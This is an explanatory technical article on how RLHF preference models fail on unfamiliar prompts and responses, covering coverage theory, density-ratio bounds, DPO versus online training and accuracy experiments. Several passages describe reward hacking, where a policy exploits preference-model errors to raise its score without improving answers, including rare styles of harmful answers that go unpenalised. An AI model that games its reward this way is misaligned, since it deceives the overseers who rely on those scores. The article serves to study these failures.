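# Out-of-distribution failure in RLHF when the preference model's coverage is unknown

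## What are the stages of RLHF, and what data is each one trained and checked on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks in which quality is easier to recognize than to define. For example, most people can pick the better of two letters of apology, even though few could write a formula for a good one. Developers collect many such choices, train a preference model (often called a reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the preference model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reported that RLHF had become the primary way to fine-tune large language models before release, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

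Each stage of RLHF produces a model or dataset that the next stage uses, often on text unlike the text developers trained and checked it on.

### From raw text to labeled comparisons

In the first stage, pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of web text. The base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, so the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard account of RLHF, used about 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for comparisons and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not document whether the reinforcement learning prompts were reused from the earlier stages.

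People wrote most of those early demonstrations, but other models now often write new ones. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reasoning demonstrations from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all models from other companies.

To collect comparisons, developers then give the fine-tuned model a prompt and sample two or more responses, and a labeler (a person, or increasingly another AI model) marks which is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers chose the better response when collecting helpfulness data, but when collecting harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, so those conversations got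 worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably a poor way to teach good behavior, and believed that the difference between the two datasets created subtle problems for later training.

A label also indicates only that the chosen response is better than the alternatives shown with it, as Lambert points out, so all of the responses may be wrong.

### The preference model

A preference model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. To learn from labels that contain no numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

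$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 imply a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first response. Equal scores imply 50%, and a gap of 3 implies 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual label. In the 73% case, this loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first response and 1.31 if the second.

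The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the label exactly as well as 2 and 1. One could add a constant to all of a prompt's scores, and a different constant for each prompt, without changing the fit. Comparisons therefore determine only the score differences within a prompt. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another, and no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

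A preference model returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything in the comparison data. No label directly constrains the score for such unfamiliar text, so it depends on how the network generalizes. Developers usually check a preference model by holding back some labeled pairs and counting how often the preferred response gets the higher score. The held-back pairs normally come from the same collection as the training pairs, so a high count is evidence about how well the model scores responses of that kind.

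### Optimizing against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage the language model becomes the policy: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training draws a prompt from a dataset, samples a complete response from the policy, obtains a single score for it from the preference model, and updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the policy as it stood when this stage began:

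$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

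The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the coefficient β, so at β = 0.1 this change lowers the score by 0.46. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

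The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which training only approximates. It indicates how strongly optimization can amplify a scoring error. If the preference model scores a bad response one point too high, the Bradley-Terry formula raises the probability that it is preferred over an otherwise equally scored response from 50% to 73%. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds of that response against any other by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

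A simpler way to use the same scores is best-of-n: sample n responses from the reference policy and keep the one that the preference model scores highest. No weights change, but the choice defines a new distribution over responses, and its distance from the old one has a formula. Rank each response by the share $u$ of the reference policy's responses that score below it. Best-of-n makes a response at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses gives

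$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. (The formula is exact if no two responses tie, and an upper bound otherwise.) The divergence grows slowly because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Best-of-n is also used to filter training data, where it is called rejection sampling. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta built Llama 3 this way, and that over six rounds the preference model only selected among sampled responses, with no reinforcement learning against its scores.

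Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, doesn't use a separate preference model. It solves the exact solution above for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences within a prompt. Developers can then minimize the loss $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\big)$ directly on labeled pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. Basic DPO samples no new responses during training, so it takes relatively little compute. The policy still has to assign a probability to every response outside the comparison data, and the pairs provide no direct evidence about those responses. The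 method remains in use, for instance as the preference loss in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026).

After optimization, developers deploy the policy to answer users' requests. They can then sample new pairs from the current policy, have them labeled, and run the later stages again. Bai and colleagues did so about once a week.

### Preference models in current post-training

Few leading developers still follow the three-step recipe of 2022 unchanged. According to Lambert and Timbers, open recipes had settled by 2024 on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer by running code against tests or comparing a result with a known solution. DeepSeek made this last stage the main part of training its R1 model in 2025. In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialists for mathematics, coding, chat and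 other domains and to merge them by distillation, in which a student model generates its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token. The order of stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning for three of the model sizes.

Preference models are still used for many of the tasks that no program can check. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA routes each sample to a verifier or a preference model, depending on the task. It then trains a chat specialist mainly by RLHF. For the larger model, Super, this specialist is the teacher on 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second.

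Many preference models are now generative, meaning that a language model writes out its reasoning about the responses before scoring them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies for the claim that generative models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its answers. Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its generative models are harder to exploit than its conventional scoring models but give noisier scores, so the developers combine both with fixed rules.

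*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the preference model, particularly a smaller or weaker one, and that substantial failures remain even when a generative preference model reasons before scoring. This is one developer's observation from its own training, not a controlled experiment, but NVIDIA acted on it by building a larger preference model with more data.

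For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria written for a single prompt. An AI judge marks the response on each criterion, and the marks add up to a reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubrics increasingly the default for such tasks. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge is still a learned model that can err on unfamiliar responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks this error by counting the criteria on which the training judge passes a response but a panel of three stronger models rejects it. Judges and preference models have also become harder to distinguish. For example, NVIDIA's chat specialist learns from a generative preference model whose reward is the average of its scores on separate rubrics.

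### Where each stage meets unfamiliar data

An input is in-distribution for a stage when similar inputs are common in the data used to train or validate that stage, and out-of-distribution when they are rare or absent. Both terms are relative to a stage. A question about inheritance tax may be in-distribution for the base model, which was trained on web text containing thousands of such questions, but out-of-distribution for the preference model, if no labeler ever compared two answers to a question like it.

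A change in either the prompts or the responses can take a preference model outside the data it was trained on. Prompt shift occurs when, for example, labelers compared answers to everyday English questions but users now ask for Portuguese contracts. It mostly comes from users or from a developer's choice of training prompts. Response shift occurs when the policy answers the same questions differently, for example at three times the length, with headings and a confident summary. Training itself produces response shift, and would do so even if the prompts never changed, because reinforcement learning works by changing what the policy writes.

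| Stage | Training data | Validation data | What developers then use it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text and other documents | Held-out documents, benchmark questions | Prompts that call for an answer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with demonstrated answers | Held-out demonstrations, benchmark questions | New prompts, with the model continuing from its own words |
| Sampling and labeling | None (labelers follow written instructions) | Agreement among labelers, spot checks | Standing in for human judgment of all later responses |
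| Preference-model training | Labeled pairs, from whichever models wrote the responses | Held-out pairs from the same collection, public benchmarks | Responses from a policy that changes throughout training |
| Reinforcement learning | Training prompts, the policy's own responses, preference-model scores | Scores on held-out prompts, chat benchmarks, some human comparisons | Requests from users |
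| Deployment | None | Tests before release | Requests that change over time |
| Next round (optional) | New pairs, usually from a recent policy | Held-out pairs from the new batch | The policy that the next round produces |

Out-of-distribution failure arises from differences between the last two columns. These differences are hardest to eliminate in the preference-model row, because the responses that matter do not exist yet when developers run the check. Casper and colleagues say that feedback should ideally cover a distribution similar to deployment, with extra examples that are difficult for the preference model. They note that, in practice, the conversations people supply are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution well.

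*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) illustrates the gap in a case where the data are known. NVIDIA reused an earlier model's RLHF dataset, which consists of HelpSteer3 (a public set of human comparisons), a selection of votes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. A generative preference model then compared every pair of responses that the new policy gave to each prompt. The public comparisons and votes predate that policy, so they cannot include its responses.

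Often even the list of datasets is missing. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that many new teams avoid the cost of collecting data by using an off-the-shelf preference model. These teams can score any response but can't look up whether anyone ever compared responses of that kind.

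## What does coverage mean, and why can a preference model with low test error still produce a bad policy?

A preference model's test error is an average over the responses in the comparison data, but the quality of the final policy depends on how the model scores the responses the policy learns to produce. Coverage describes how well the comparison data represents those responses. When coverage is poor, a preference model can have low test error and still badly overrate the responses that optimization makes more likely.

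### Measuring coverage with a density ratio

Some process produced the responses in the comparison data. Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the probability that this process gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The density ratio compares the policy with it:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

At a ratio of 1, the response is as common in the policy's output as in the data. At a ratio of 500, the policy produces it 500 times as often, so users will see it far more often than labelers did. Prompt shift adds another factor, the prompt's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the data.

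The minimum requirement for coverage is support, meaning that $\mu$ is above zero wherever $\pi$ is. Language models meet it almost automatically, because their final softmax step gives every token some probability. But support alone is of little practical use, because a dataset of a million pairs will most likely contain no example of a kind of response whose probability under $\mu$ is one in ten million. Useful coverage also requires moderate density ratios.

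Coverage also depends on which policies one wants to cover. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict condition called global coverage, which requires that no density ratio exceed a single constant for any policy, prompt or response. One possible policy always gives the least likely response, so the constant must be at least one divided by that response's probability. A 100-token response whose tokens each had a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the constant would have to be at least about $10^{30}$.

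Covering one target policy is much easier than covering every policy. If a good policy's responses mostly resemble the compared ones, the data can provide evidence that it is good while providing almost no evidence about other policies. But the optimizer can't identify the good policy, so it may select an uncovered one whose responses the preference model overrates. Covering a good policy therefore helps only if training also discounts the scores of uncovered policies.

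These ratios treat every text as a separate item. No dataset covers much at that level, because two long responses almost never match word for word. Preference models are useful because they generalize. The network turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them, so training on one labeled pair also changes the scores of other responses with similar features.

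In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), with true scores of 10, 5.5 and 1. Labelers compare only the first two. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, those comparisons also determine how far the third response scores below the second. The features change in the same way from the second response to the third as from the first to the second, so the score must drop by another 4.5 points. The data therefore cover the third response in feature space, although labelers never compared it.

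Song and colleagues simulated training with and without such shared features. In one simulation, they described 100 responses by 16 features and drew 10,000 comparisons from 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which no comparison had included. In the other simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, whose true scores were random.

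In the successful simulation, true quality was a weighted sum of the same features the model used. This isn't guaranteed for real networks. If the careful answers in the data were also the long ones, a preference model may give any long answer a high score.

### Why teams rarely know the coverage

To compute a density ratio, a team needs a response's probability under both the policy and the process that produced the comparisons. The first is easy to get, but the second usually isn't.

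Teams using an off-the-shelf preference model may not have the response pairs it was trained on. Developers who publish the pairs may have mixed several collections without recording which model wrote each response. Knowing the model's name isn't always enough to calculate a response's probability, since the owner may not release the weights, and the probability depends on sampling settings such as temperature. Responses written by people have no known probability.

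Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, point out that practical pipelines commonly reuse comparisons of responses from other models. This weakens the KL penalty as a safeguard, because the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not from the comparison data. If a different model wrote the compared responses, the policy's answers can be out-of-distribution for the preference model before reinforcement learning begins, when the KL divergence is still zero.

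The test set has the same gaps as the training data, because both normally come from the same collection. Drawing more samples from that collection helps only slowly, because the responses with the largest density ratios are rare in it.

### How far optimization can enlarge an average error

Suppose a team did know the density ratios. It could then bound the error that matters using the error it can measure. Let $e(x,y)$ be the preference model's score minus the true score, after removing the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Fix a prompt and take the average size of the error under the policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns it into a weighted average over the data:

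$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}|e| = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,|e| = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,|e| = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w\,|e|\big]$$

This step needs support, since otherwise it would divide by zero. Next comes the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares (a root-mean-square is the square root of the average square):

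$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[w^2]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the data. The factor before it is the most that optimization can multiply that error. It equals 1 when the policy matches the data and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are rare in the data.

For best-of-n one can calculate it exactly. Suppose the reference policy also wrote the compared responses. The density ratio at rank $u$ is then $n u^{n-1}$, the same factor that determines the KL divergence. If no scores tie, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

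$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[w^2] = \int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible enlargement | What an error of 0.1 can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 71 | 7.1 |

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, but the enlargement grows roughly with the square root of n/2. An error of 2.2 points is large because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, it produces a predicted 90% preference for one of two equally good responses.

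This is a worst case. To reach 2.2 at n = 1,000, the preference model would have to be almost exactly right on the lower 99% of responses and overrate the very highest by up to 4.5 points. Errors do far less harm when they are unrelated to quality and equally large everywhere. For example, if true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the preference model overrates the response that best-of-1,000 selects by only about 0.03 points on average.

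So preference models with the same test error can have an average error of 0.03 or 2.2 after selection, depending on where their errors lie. Selection tends to favor overrated responses, since overrating is one way to reach the top of the ranking, but we can't know how strongly without data on top-ranked responses.

A better selection method can't remove the dependence on coverage in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by the same mean squared density ratio, but for the better policy one hopes to match rather than the policy one ends up with. They prove that for any selection method there is some problem on which the chosen responses fall short of that better policy by at least a quarter of the product in the bound. (The result applies once the mean squared ratio is allowed to reach 16.)

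Developers also rarely measure the error that appears in the bound, and instead report accuracy on held-out pairs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a small pairwise error doesn't imply a small squared error, or vice versa. A model that triples every score difference ranks all pairs correctly but has a large squared error. If most responses are nearly tied, tiny errors can reverse many rankings.

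*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the wider problem objective mismatch. Developers train the preference model to predict labels, train the policy to score higher under that model, and evaluate the result on tasks that users care about. They tend to assume that success at each step carries over to the next, but nothing in the training procedure ensures it.

### A rare response that the test set misses

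A single flaw can produce the worst case. Suppose each prompt has one kind of bad response, perhaps an answer in a strange format, that the reference policy gives one time in 10,000. All other responses are equally good. The bad one is actually a point worse than the others, but the preference model scores it a point higher.

About 2 test pairs in 10,000 would include the bad response, so the flaw lowers test accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. That drop is too small to notice, because with 10,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 75%, chance alone moves the result by about 0.4 points.

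Yet a policy can learn to give the bad response every time. The KL divergence is then log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.92, less than the one-point gain in score. The exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the bad response 69% of the time. If the preference model scored it two points above the rest instead of one, the odds in its favor would be nearly 50,000 to 1. Best-of-1,000 selects the bad response whenever it appears among the samples, but that happens on only about 10% of prompts.

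The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is exact for the policy that always gives the bad response. The model's error is 2 points on one response in 10,000, so its root-mean-square error is 0.02. The density ratio for that response is 10,000, so the square root of the mean squared ratio is 100. Multiplying 0.02 by 100 gives a bound of 2 points on the average error, which equals the actual average error under this policy.

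This response is within the support of the data, and a dataset of 50,000 pairs would contain about ten examples of it. Whether ten labels are enough to correct the score depends on how noisy they are and how the model generalizes from the rest of the data.

### When low training error guarantees a good policy

In a LessWrong post summarizing a conference paper, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask which data distributions make low training error sufficient for a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true score falls below the best policy's, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every preference model with an average error below some tolerance ε leads to an optimized policy with regret below some limit L. The error is the absolute difference between the model's score and the true score, divided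 by the range of true scores.

Their positive result is that any distribution that gives every prompt-response pair some probability is safe if ε is small enough. But the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair. If that probability is one in a billion and the regret limit is 0.1, their formula guarantees safety only for errors below about 7 in 100 billion, at best. They show that one can't relax the formula by more than a factor of √2. A distribution with such rare pairs has full support but not useful coverage, because no realistic amount of training would reach the required error.

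In the negative result, a data distribution is unsafe for a fixed error limit ε if some bad policy gives only responses that together make up less than a share ε of the data. A preference model can overrate just those responses, be right about all the others, and still have an average error below ε. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers come in many styles, and the data will barely include some of them, such as answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A preference model could reward harmful answers in that style without a noticeable rise in training error.

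Adding data of the right kind may not solve this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose responses don't overlap, every data distribution is unsafe. At a tolerance of ε = 1%, a hundred styles of harmful answer are enough, because they can't each make up more than 1% of a dataset.

Regularization, such as the KL penalty, makes these conditions harder to meet but doesn't remove them. With the penalty, an error has to be larger to pull the policy toward a bad response, so the response must be rarer for the average error to stay low. The threshold falls from ε to ε/(1 + C), where C depends on the problem and the strength of the penalty. The theorem considers only the worst possible policy. The positive result is now that, for a small enough ε, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy wasn't already optimal for the penalized objective.

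Fluri and colleagues also prove a version for RLHF with Bradley-Terry labels, comparisons sampled from the reference policy and a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one response that is poor enough and that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give. They expect language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

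How much this matters in practice depends on how likely training is to produce a preference model that leads to a bad policy, which the theorems don't address. They count a distribution as unsafe if even one low-error preference model leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The authors say that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

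That caution seems right, but the large number of rare responses partly offsets it. Training produces only one preference model, but policy optimization then searches an enormous range of responses for ones that model scores highly. If there were 100,000 rare styles of bad answer and the model seriously overrated only one in a thousand, optimization could still find a hundred overrated styles.

For the case without regularization, Fluri and colleagues give a set of linear inequalities that test exactly whether a distribution is safe. But the coefficients depend on the true scores, which a team would need a preference model to estimate, so Fluri and colleagues limit the test's use to theory and toy problems.

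### What one misleading label can do

The errors described so far come from responses that the data barely include. Sparse data also cause a problem when labels are noisy, because there may be no second label to correct a misleading one.

Rashidinejad and Tian work through a case with three possible responses, which the initial policy gives equally often. The comparison data include the best response many times and a poor one only once. If the poor response is one point lower in reward, a labeler under the Bradley-Terry model still prefers it to the best one 27% of the time, so that single comparison may well favor it. DPO then raises the poor response's probability relative to the best one's, and no other label counteracts the increase.

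DPO and two variants, IPO and SimPO, can provably fail this way no matter how many pairs the dataset contains or how strong the KL penalty is. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy's reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. χPO, which uses a stronger penalty, also fails at some settings. This can happen even when the policy stays close to where it started.

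The same noise can also make a good policy worse. In Rashidinejad and Tian's other example, the initial policy is the best available, but the comparison data rarely include its best response. An unlucky rejection makes training suppress that response, and the policy loses more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

Each response in these examples has its own separate parameter, so a label on one response teaches nothing about the quality of another. One might hope that shared features would solve the problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that they need not. The true score in their example is a weighted sum of three features, and the dataset has n comparisons:

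| Response | Features | True score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

D is the best response. A and B differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons give a good estimate of its weight. C and D also differ only in that feature, so the data cover D's advantage over C in feature space even though no labeler saw D.

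The weight of the first feature depends on the single comparison between B and C. The labeler prefers B with a probability of about 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a preference model, gives the first feature a positive weight, because it chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The model then scores A above D, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring option chooses A or B and loses at least a full point. More comparisons between A and B don't help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for any n above 1.

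A pessimistic estimate succeeds on the same data. It uses the lowest score that is reasonably consistent with the labels, instead of the most likely one. This lowers the scores of A and B a lot, because they depend on the poorly measured first feature, but lowers D's score only a little. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For this to work, the data need only cover one good policy in feature space.

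Zhu and colleagues assume, though, that the features are fixed and known and that the true score is a weighted sum of them. For general nonlinear models, their error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data one collects. Practical forms of pessimism for neural networks have to approximate the uncertainty another way.

### What offline and online training need

Offline methods such as basic DPO use only a fixed set of response pairs, while online methods also score fresh samples from the policy. Song and colleagues prove that the two need different amounts of coverage, assuming the reference policy generated the paired responses.

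DPO needs global coverage. Its implied score, $\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, has no upper limit, and its loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data. One proof of this uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference policy. DPO can fit the data closely while giving the first two slightly too little probability, which leaves some for the third. The KL divergence is then infinite, and the KL-penalized objective falls to minus infinity.

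Online reinforcement learning needs less coverage. If the preference model's scores always lie between −R and R, the optimized policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference policy, so density ratios need to be bounded only for policies within that distance. In both cases, the policy's shortfall is guaranteed to be at most proportional to this bound on the ratios times the root-mean-square score error on the data.

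The difference may be smaller in practice than the theorems imply. The proof about DPO uses a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. A softmax model never gives exactly zero, and Rashidinejad and Tian criticize the result for relying on events whose probability approaches zero. The limit on KL divergence in the condition for online methods can also be very loose. It is 100 nats when scores range from −5 to 5 and β = 0.1.

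Song and colleagues acknowledge that density ratios can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If a policy gives some response 1% of the time and the reference policy gives it about once in 2.2 million answers, the density ratio is 22,000. The divergence can still be as low as 0.09 nats, because the change affects so few of the policy's answers.

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy based on the theory, which keeps DPO's loss but adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained this way to summarize Reddit posts, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%. These results fit the claim that DPO's problem comes partly from responses outside its data. The method still did worse than published results for online reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues suggest that a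 separately trained preference model may generalize better.

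## How much accuracy do preference models lose on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Coverage theory describes what can go wrong in the worst case, so measuring how much accuracy real preference models lose requires experiments. In the simplest experiment, which involves no reinforcement learning, researchers change the prompts or responses given to a trained preference model and count how often it still scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy drops by anywhere from about 2 to more than 20 percentage points. In the one test that changed prompts and responses separately, changing the responses reduced accuracy about three times as much as changing the prompts.

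### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a preference model from the OpenAssistant project, small by current standards, and a public set of human comparisons between summaries. Each prompt is a text to summarize, and the responses are two summaries of it. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

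| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Machine translation introduces mistakes, so part of the 6.6-point drop may come from those mistakes rather than from unfamiliar text.

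One likely reason for the difference is that both responses share the prompt. A preference model can rank many pairs from the responses alone, since a clear summary usually beats a clumsy one whatever the article is about. LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A preference model that barely used the prompt would give the same result, so the result doesn't show that the model is robust. Such a model would fail to detect that a well-written summary was of the wrong article.

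The last column of the table concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. The calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, with each bin weighted by its number of pairs.

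LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English texts to see how calibration changes with the size of a shift. They inserted, deleted or replaced each word with some probability, using random English words. Lightly scrambling the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, making the model overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original summaries. Scrambling the prompts made little difference to calibration. The translated texts gave results similar to scrambling about 15% of the words, which is in the overconfident range.

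Good calibration on heavily scrambled text doesn't show that the preference model is useful there. A model that gives both responses nearly equal scores and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless for training. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the human labels may no longer apply once the text is mostly random words. The range where the model is overconfident matters more for RLHF, because a policy usually keeps writing fluent text as its answers drift away from the ones people compared.

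### A detector that uses only the scores

LeVine and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar inputs. They adapted the Energy Score, a method for image classifiers and similar models, to the two scores that a preference model gives a pair:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\right)$$

A high $S$ means that both scores are low, so the method treats the pair as unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues chose this method partly because it requires neither the preference model's internal activations nor its training data.

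The detector's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar pair as less familiar than a random familiar one, so chance is 50%. It reached 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% for both. These scores are too low for most practical uses. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified about 71% of the other group when only the prompts or only the responses were translated, and 60% when both were.

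A more basic problem is that the formula treats low scores as a sign of unfamiliarity. It would flag two familiar but poor answers as unfamiliar and miss an unfamiliar answer that the preference model overrates, which is the kind that optimization tends to find. Adding a constant to both scores also changes $S$ by the same amount, but comparisons don't determine that constant for any prompt.

### Separate preference models and the one implicit in DPO

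Song and colleagues suggested that a separately trained preference model may generalize better than the one implicit in a DPO policy. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training both kinds on the same comparisons.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally good, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. When Lin and colleagues tested them on five other datasets, where both the prompts and the responses differed, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of the experiments.

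They also tried to isolate each kind of shift. For response shift, they kept the prompts of one dataset and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same group of people had labeled. This changes the responses somewhat too, because a summary of a news article differs from a summary of a Reddit post. The implicit model was less accurate than the separate model in both cases. Over five shifted settings, three of which mixed both kinds of shift, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

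Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture that could explain this: DPO has to learn to generate good responses, which may be harder than learning to tell two responses apart. The gap is modest, and they tested only models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on English chat and summaries. But the gap carried over to training when they used each kind of model to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The final policy won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when the separate model labeled the pairs, and 11.1% when the implicit one did.

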